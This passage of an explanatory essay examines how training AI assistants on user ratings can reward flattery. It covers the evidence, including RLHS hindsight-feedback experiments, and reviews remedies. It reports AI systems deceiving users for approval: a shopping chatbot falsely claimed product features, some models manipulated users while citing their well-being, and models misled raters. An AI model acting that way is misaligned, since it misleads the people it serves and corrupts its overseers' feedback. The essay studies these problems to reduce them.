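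The harms were limited. People with the flattering AI spent about as much time with others as the neutral group, and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being or intellectual humility. The researchers had designated satisfaction with social interactions in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main one, so that result needs replication. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with a flattering AI did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral AI. This suggests that the disapproving version contributed to Cheng and colleagues' results, though the two studies asked different questions.

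Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels. When asked which AI they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Disempowering conversations and their ratings

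Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They used privacy-preserving software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three patterns: Claude might give a user false beliefs, the user might hand over moral judgments to Claude, or the user might let Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages. The researchers call these patterns disempowering because they could leave a user with beliefs or actions that don't reflect the facts or the user's own values.

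Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would still include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, and in those where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

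This fits the idea that ratings reflect a harm only if users notice it before they rate. Most users who adopted false beliefs showed no sign of doubting them, so they had no reason to give a low rating. However, the researchers identified harmful actions partly from expressions of regret, so low ratings for those conversations are not surprising.

The ratings can't show that users would have preferred a disempowering answer to a better one, because people who ask for moral support may give more thumbs-up whatever answer they get. The randomized experiments on flattery are better evidence of such a preference.

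Sharma and colleagues also used one of Anthropic's preference models to compare answers to the same prompt. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude generate 32 answers to each. Picking the answers the model scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were. So the model did not show the bias that the ratings suggested, but it did not correct it either. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so a model trained only on thumbs-up ratings might behave differently.

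### How far the comparison with tutors holds

People rate both tutors and assistants before the full consequences are clear. In the Harvard physics experiment, students felt they had learned more from lectures, although they had learned less. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people rated flattering answers higher. In both cases, a developer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the version with a hidden drawback.

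The evidence of delayed harm is much stronger for tutoring systems than for assistants. Researchers have repeatedly tested learners without help weeks after practice and found large differences that did not show up during the practice session. For assistants, the longest experiment on flattery described here lasted three weeks and found a small effect on how people felt about their social lives. Assistants could do more harm over years of use, but nobody has run a trial long enough to test this.

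Users at least sometimes misjudge the harm of an assistant's flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants called the flattering AI objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, although the flattering AI had been instructed to take their side. But some people may know that flattery is poor advice and still want it. Better information would help users who are mistaken, but it might not change the minds of those who enjoy being agreed with.

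The biggest difference between tutors and assistants is that a learner uses a tutor to gain a skill, while many people use an assistant to get something done. A tutor that gives the full solution is handing over the answer, but someone who asks for a translated letter wants the whole letter. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that people with GPS may lose the ability to steer by the stars without losing any control over their lives. The drop in unaided performance after AI help matters only if the person will later need to work without that help, as a student in an exam does.

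An assistant can't always tell what kind of user it has. A professional programmer and a student may paste in the same broken function. A complete fix will probably please them both, but the student may have missed a chance to learn.

Assistants, unlike tutors, also have no agreed later test. Most people would accept a good algebra exam as the measure of an algebra tutor's success. But if an assistant advises someone to leave a partner, whether the couple are still together a year later doesn't settle whether the advice was good. Sharma and colleagues would judge it by whether the person's actions fit that person's own values, but a transcript rarely reveals those values.

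Developers can measure sycophancy more easily than its consequences. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back and speak frankly when people asked for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic has since halved the rate for relationships with targeted training, but this does not show that users made better decisions. The company says that what good guidance from AI means, and how to measure it, are still open questions.

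### When satisfaction is the right target

For many tasks, a user's rating rarely conflicts with the later result. How well the two agree depends mainly on how much the user can check before rating.

| Request | What the user can judge at once | What may only appear later |
|---|---|---|
| Put a list of references into alphabetical order | Whether the order is right | Almost nothing |
| Fix a bug in a program | Whether the program now runs | A security flaw |
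| Explain a step in algebra homework | Whether the explanation seems clear | Whether the student can do the step in an exam |
| Advise on a quarrel with a sister | Whether the advice is comforting | How the sister reacts |

Requests like the first are common. In Sharma and colleagues' data, software development made up about 40% of conversations and had one of the lowest risks of disempowerment. But ratings can be unreliable even when that risk is low. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters about answers to factual and programming questions. A user who can run a program and inspect its output gives a more reliable rating than one who can only read the assistant's description.

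Ratings also contain information that developers can't easily get elsewhere. Users know what they were trying to do, which a paid rater has to guess. Han and colleagues argue that expert raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. In their experiments, answers that earned more hearts generally scored higher for helpfulness, although putting too much weight on hearts reduced helpfulness. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful after the GPT-4o episode, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

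Another reason to respect user satisfaction is that the alternatives can be paternalistic. A developer who overrides users' preferences for their own good has to judge what is good for them, and may be wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn that even a well-meaning assistant can disempower people by replacing their values with its own. They also accept that users may have good reasons to defer to an assistant, as patients often do with doctors. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, when models had learned to manipulate users, their written reasoning almost always justified the manipulation by appealing to the users' well-being. An assistant with the goal of improving people's lives could therefore also manipulate them.

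Comfort can also be valuable in itself. Someone who has just lost a job may want to feel understood before hearing advice, and may be right to rate a kind answer highly. The three-week experiment found no sign that flattery harmed people's emotional well-being, so developers have little basis for treating every warm answer as a failure.

Satisfaction is therefore a reasonable target when users can check the result, bear most of the consequences themselves, and would probably give the same rating a month later. But one assistant handles every kind of request, and what it learns from ratings on some can affect its answers to others. At Meta, hearts clustered in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, yet training on them made the assistant's tone more bubbly overall. A user who wants a bug fixed may get a cheerful answer that is less useful for fixing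 it.

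## Choosing better training signals for assistants

Developers can train an assistant on more than its users' first reactions. The best-tested alternative is to collect ratings after users know how things turned out, but the main experiment was about shopping, where outcomes are easy to check. There is less evidence on homework help or advice about a quarrel, and developers will probably have to combine several imperfect signals.

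### Ratings given after the outcome

When users rate advice before they know how it turned out, an assistant can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters a simulated outcome first. With a shopping assistant, their method works as follows:

1. A language model plays a customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. It asks a shop's chatbot about three televisions, whose full specifications only the chatbot can see.
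2. The simulated customer buys one of the televisions or leaves without buying.
3. A "world model", which is also a language model, works out what happens next. Here, that means whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. Knowing this, the simulated customer compares the chatbot with another shop's and picks the one that gave better service.
5. Training makes answers like the preferred chatbot's more likely.

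Without step 3, this is ordinary training on immediate approval. The researchers trained chatbots both ways and scored the value of each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a $1,200 product would have been enough scored 0.8.

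One chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of its customers' purchases was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the same model was trained on hindsight feedback, the average value of customers' purchases was 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, assigning half to each. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then found out whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

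| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost no help in telling which chatbot served people better. But the purchases were imaginary, and the researchers had written the requirements. The human participants only tested the chatbots, while a language model supplied all the training feedback. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios.

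Simulated outcomes are easy to produce, but they have to be accurate. A world model can use a product's specifications to determine whether a television has 8K resolution, but it can only estimate how someone's sister will react to an angry message. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant can't distort the simulated outcome, because the world model doesn't rely on what the assistant told the user. The assistant can still learn to give advice that works only in the simulation. If the simulation makes the sister too forgiving, training will favour advising the user to send the message.

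An assistant could also exploit whatever the outcome doesn't measure. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot could avoid bad second ratings by discouraging purchases. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment similarly talked users out of booking.

Developers can instead ask users about real outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose following up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would use them for training only after validating them.

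How long to wait before asking a user for a rating depends on how long the consequences of the conversation last. In Liang and colleagues' mathematical model, each time step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, so the share of the total weight that falls after step $N$ is $\gamma^{N+1}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per week, a rating after 4 weeks leaves out 59% of the weight and a rating after 26 weeks leaves out 6%. But few users will remember a conversation from six months ago well enough to rate it.

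The user's next message is a much quicker signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows the model a user's complaint, such as a reminder to answer only yes or no. The method then finds the words in the original answer that the model would be less likely to write after seeing the complaint, and trains the model to use them less. This can correct an ignored instruction, but not bad advice that the user is still happy with.

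Anderson and colleagues give an example of a problem that neither a single rating nor the next message would reveal. Someone repeatedly asks an assistant about ambiguous romantic signals, and each time it replies that the other person is probably just busy. The answer is reasonable once, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation. The most resource-intensive remedy is to collect whole histories and train on the ones that people regret least. A less intensive one is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The least intensive is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as sympathizing with users without endorsing their view of events. The last two methods still rely on proxies, and an assistant could learn to produce the features without benefiting the user.

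### How much weight the later outcome needs

Collecting later ratings changes nothing if they are given too little weight. In the invented example below, users rate two styles of answer immediately and again a month later. The developer gives the later rating a weight of $w$ and the immediate rating $1-w$.

| | Agreeable answers | Frank answers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Rating a month later | 2.8 | 3.8 |
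| Combined score, $w$ = 0.25 | 4.15 | 3.95 |
| Combined score, $w$ = 0.375 | 3.925 | 3.925 |
| Combined score, $w$ = 0.5 | 3.70 | 3.90 |

Agreeable answers lead by 0.6 points at first and trail by 1.0 later, so the preferred style changes at

$$w^* = \frac{0.6}{0.6+1.0} = 0.375$$

A developer who chose a weight of 0.25 would follow up with users and still train the assistant to be agreeable.

The later rating may need more weight in practice. Most users won't answer a follow-up, so the developer has to train a model to predict the later rating of each answer. If that model detects only half of the real difference between the styles, it predicts a gap of 0.5 points instead of 1.0. The later rating then needs a weight above 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55, so even equal weights would favour agreeable answers.

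For requests with no later consequences, the answer that users like better wins at any weight below 1.

### Checking what users can do alone

Later ratings can't reveal a learning loss that users never notice, as happened with pupils who used the plain chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' trial. A developer can measure learning directly by randomly assigning users who want to learn to different versions of the assistant, then asking a sample of them to solve a problem without it a week later.

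Such a check can reveal benefits as well as harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports an experiment in which 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI. These students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD) a week later.

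The delayed check also helped distinguish students who had learned from those who had only handed in better work. Students who had AI do the writing submitted higher-rated essays than the control group, but this advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote another essay without AI. The evidence about this kind of use is weak because students chose how to use the AI and, going by the study's percentages, only about seven had it do the writing.

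Developers may be able to detect lost learning in records they already have. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It used differences in how easily students could use AI on a problem and in whether they were supervised, and found that AI had reduced both study time and learning. This approach requires no extra work from users, but it only works where some of the use is supervised.

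OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a more ambitious system that the company is building to track the same learners over time, including their recall, persistence and motivation. The company is testing it with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia. Some of the system's measures are automatic judgments of conversations, which can be wrong in the same ways as any other proxy. Scores from standardized tests and school exams are better evidence, as long as students take them without AI.

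The main drawback of unaided checks is the time they take from users. The formula for trial size gives about 1,570 people per version to detect a difference of 0.1 SD. If one in 20 invited users finishes the test, the developer has to invite 31,400 per version. A large company can easily do that, but such a low response rate could bias the comparison.

Users could cheat with another chatbot, though they have little reason to if nothing depends on their score. A greater risk is that training teaches the assistant to drill users on the test questions. Developers can reduce this risk by changing the questions often and by using the results to choose between versions of the assistant rather than to reward its individual answers.

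### Asking whether the user wants to learn

OpenAI's study mode, Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's learning mode all use questions to guide users who want to learn. OpenAI launched study mode as a set of written instructions to its ordinary model, which The Decoder noted could make the mode's behaviour inconsistent. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what works.

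OpenAI tested study mode in a randomized trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in two subjects. The control group studied with ordinary web searches and videos. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into some students' study time. OpenAI published these results in March 2026, while it was still analysing the data.

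The evidence for Guided Learning is the trial in Sierra Leone, where it raised scores by 0.26 SD. *Teaching with Gemini* reports that teachers in both groups had the same training, so training alone can't explain the gain. Pupils who started out better at mathematics benefited more. If the effect changes linearly with prior ability, pupils 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD and pupils 1 SD below average gained about 0.06 SD. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* describes learning mode as a thinking partner that guides students' discovery, but there appears to be no published trial of how much students learn with it.

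Neither trial compared a study mode with the same company's ordinary chatbot. Developers need that comparison because the undergraduates who studied gene editing and similar topics also learned more with ordinary chatbots. In the closest comparison, students did better with Bastani and colleagues' guarded tutor than with the plain chat, but the tutor also had the correct solutions.

The study modes may also adapt too little to each learner. *TeachLM* (2025) describes a hands-on test in which all three spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to achieve. When the student was confused, Gemini and Claude kept rephrasing the question without looking for the cause. The test was informal, and the companies have since released newer models.

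A good study mode helps only the people who turn it on. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) studied an assistant for computer science courses that let students pick a mode. Homework mode accounted for 54% of conversations, and students tended to overlook practice mode. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* found that students became more likely to seek answers during assessment periods, even with tools designed for teaching, so a student who chose to learn early in the term may want only the answer just before a deadline.

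Anderson and colleagues suggest asking users which role they want: a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. An assistant could also remember a stated goal, such as learning Python for a job interview, and apply it only to Python questions. It could still offer the full answer in one tap, so that a wrong guess about what the user wants is only a minor inconvenience.

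If the assistant infers the user's goal on its own, developers should not train that inference on ratings. Users in a hurry will probably rate a direct answer higher, so the assistant would learn to treat nearly everyone as only wanting the task done. Developers can instead check its inferences against what a random sample of users say they want.

### Fixed limits beside the reward

When a developer adds everything into one score, a large enough gain in approval can make up for any amount of flattery. Suppose a change to an assistant raises its average rating by 0.10 points but increases unjustified agreement from 2% of answers to 6%. If the developer subtracts 2 points for each such answer, the penalty grows by only 0.08, and the change still looks worthwhile. A fixed limit rules it out:

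$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[\text{rating}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{unjustified agreement}) \le 0.03$$

Anderson and colleagues recommend limits of this kind on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouraging users to escalate conflicts, but they did not test them. The nearest evidence from tutoring is a simulation in which EDUARDO's pass-or-fail checks roughly halved how often the tutor gave away answers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI decided to let behaviour problems block a release, which is also a fixed limit, applied after training instead of during it.

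A limit on the average rate of harm can still allow serious harm to a few people. If an assistant encouraged harmful habits only in the vulnerable 2% of users from Williams and colleagues' experiment, its overall rate would be at most 2%, within a limit of 3%. Developers therefore need to check the rate separately for users who seem vulnerable, though they may not be able to identify all of these users.

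Enforcing a limit also requires a judge model, which takes computing time and makes mistakes. If the judge misses a third of unjustified agreement, a measured rate of 3% is really 4.5%. Training may widen the gap by favouring the kinds of flattery that the judge misses. If the judge is too strict, the assistant may stop agreeing with people who are right.

### Written principles

Developers can also train an assistant on a written description of how it should treat its users. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's models use a written constitution to criticize and revise their own answers during training, which reduces the company's reliance on human feedback. OpenAI says that in its comparable document, the Model Spec, it asks models to work out what users are trying to achieve and to give critical feedback when appropriate.

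*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that Claude should not flatter users or encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. The document also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, with people returning because it makes their lives better.

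Principles like these are easy to apply to new situations, including ones that no rating or test has measured. Askell and colleagues generally prefer them to strict rules, partly because training on a narrow rule can have wider effects. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when that isn't useful, might learn to prioritize protecting itself over helping. But they acknowledge that relying on judgment makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

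There is little evidence on whether written principles leave users better off. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in some of Claude's conversations. An assistant could also learn to sound principled without following its principles. For example, it might end every emotional conversation by mentioning friends and family, which a judge model may reward, while still encouraging the user to come back to it first.

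### Objections and replies

Training an assistant to improve people's lives can be paternalistic, because the developer has to decide what counts as an improvement. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose a long-term mode for themselves, see a brief reason whenever the assistant disagrees with them, and be free to overrule it or switch the mode off. Hindsight ratings are also less paternalistic than they may seem, because the user is still the judge and knows more by then.

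These replies don't fully answer the objection. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many people prefer a flattering AI, so a mode that users have to choose may not reach those who most need it. Later ratings can also be distorted, since someone who left a partner on an assistant's advice has a strong motive to believe the advice was good. The constitution's test of what a person would endorse on reflection has a similar weakness, because the assistant has to guess the answer.

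Learning how advice turned out raises a privacy problem, because a company has to ask about users' quarrels, health or work and link the answers to earlier conversations. Anderson and colleagues reply that the company should collect as little as possible, and only from people who agree. It could ask one question, such as whether the user regrets following the advice, and then delete the link between the answer and the conversation. But people who agree to follow-ups may differ from those who don't, and other people involved, such as a sister the user quarrelled with, never agreed to be part of the data. Simulating outcomes would avoid collecting this data, but simulated outcomes are only guesses about the real consequences.

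Later outcomes arrive slowly and depend on much besides the assistant's answer. By the time a developer knows whether advice helped, a newer model may have replaced the one that gave it. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already optimize for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives without anyone auditing the results. That is a good reason to measure later outcomes, but they are still too imprecise to train on. Developers can still use them to check quicker surrogate measures.

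A company whose assistant disagrees with users may lose them to one that flatters them, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest. Anderson and colleagues reply that a company can keep its usual default and offer the long-term mode as an option. This limits the commercial risk, but users who don't choose that mode still get an assistant trained to please. They also want companies to disclose what each mode optimizes for, which would help users who want frank advice but may not sway those who prefer flattery.

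In Liang and colleagues' test with people, the honest chatbot did almost as well as the other at first, and far better once buyers knew what they had bought. A shop that wants repeat customers therefore has a commercial reason to train its chatbot with hindsight. The incentive is weaker for personal advice, because a user who never apologized to a friend may never find out that the friend would have forgiven them.
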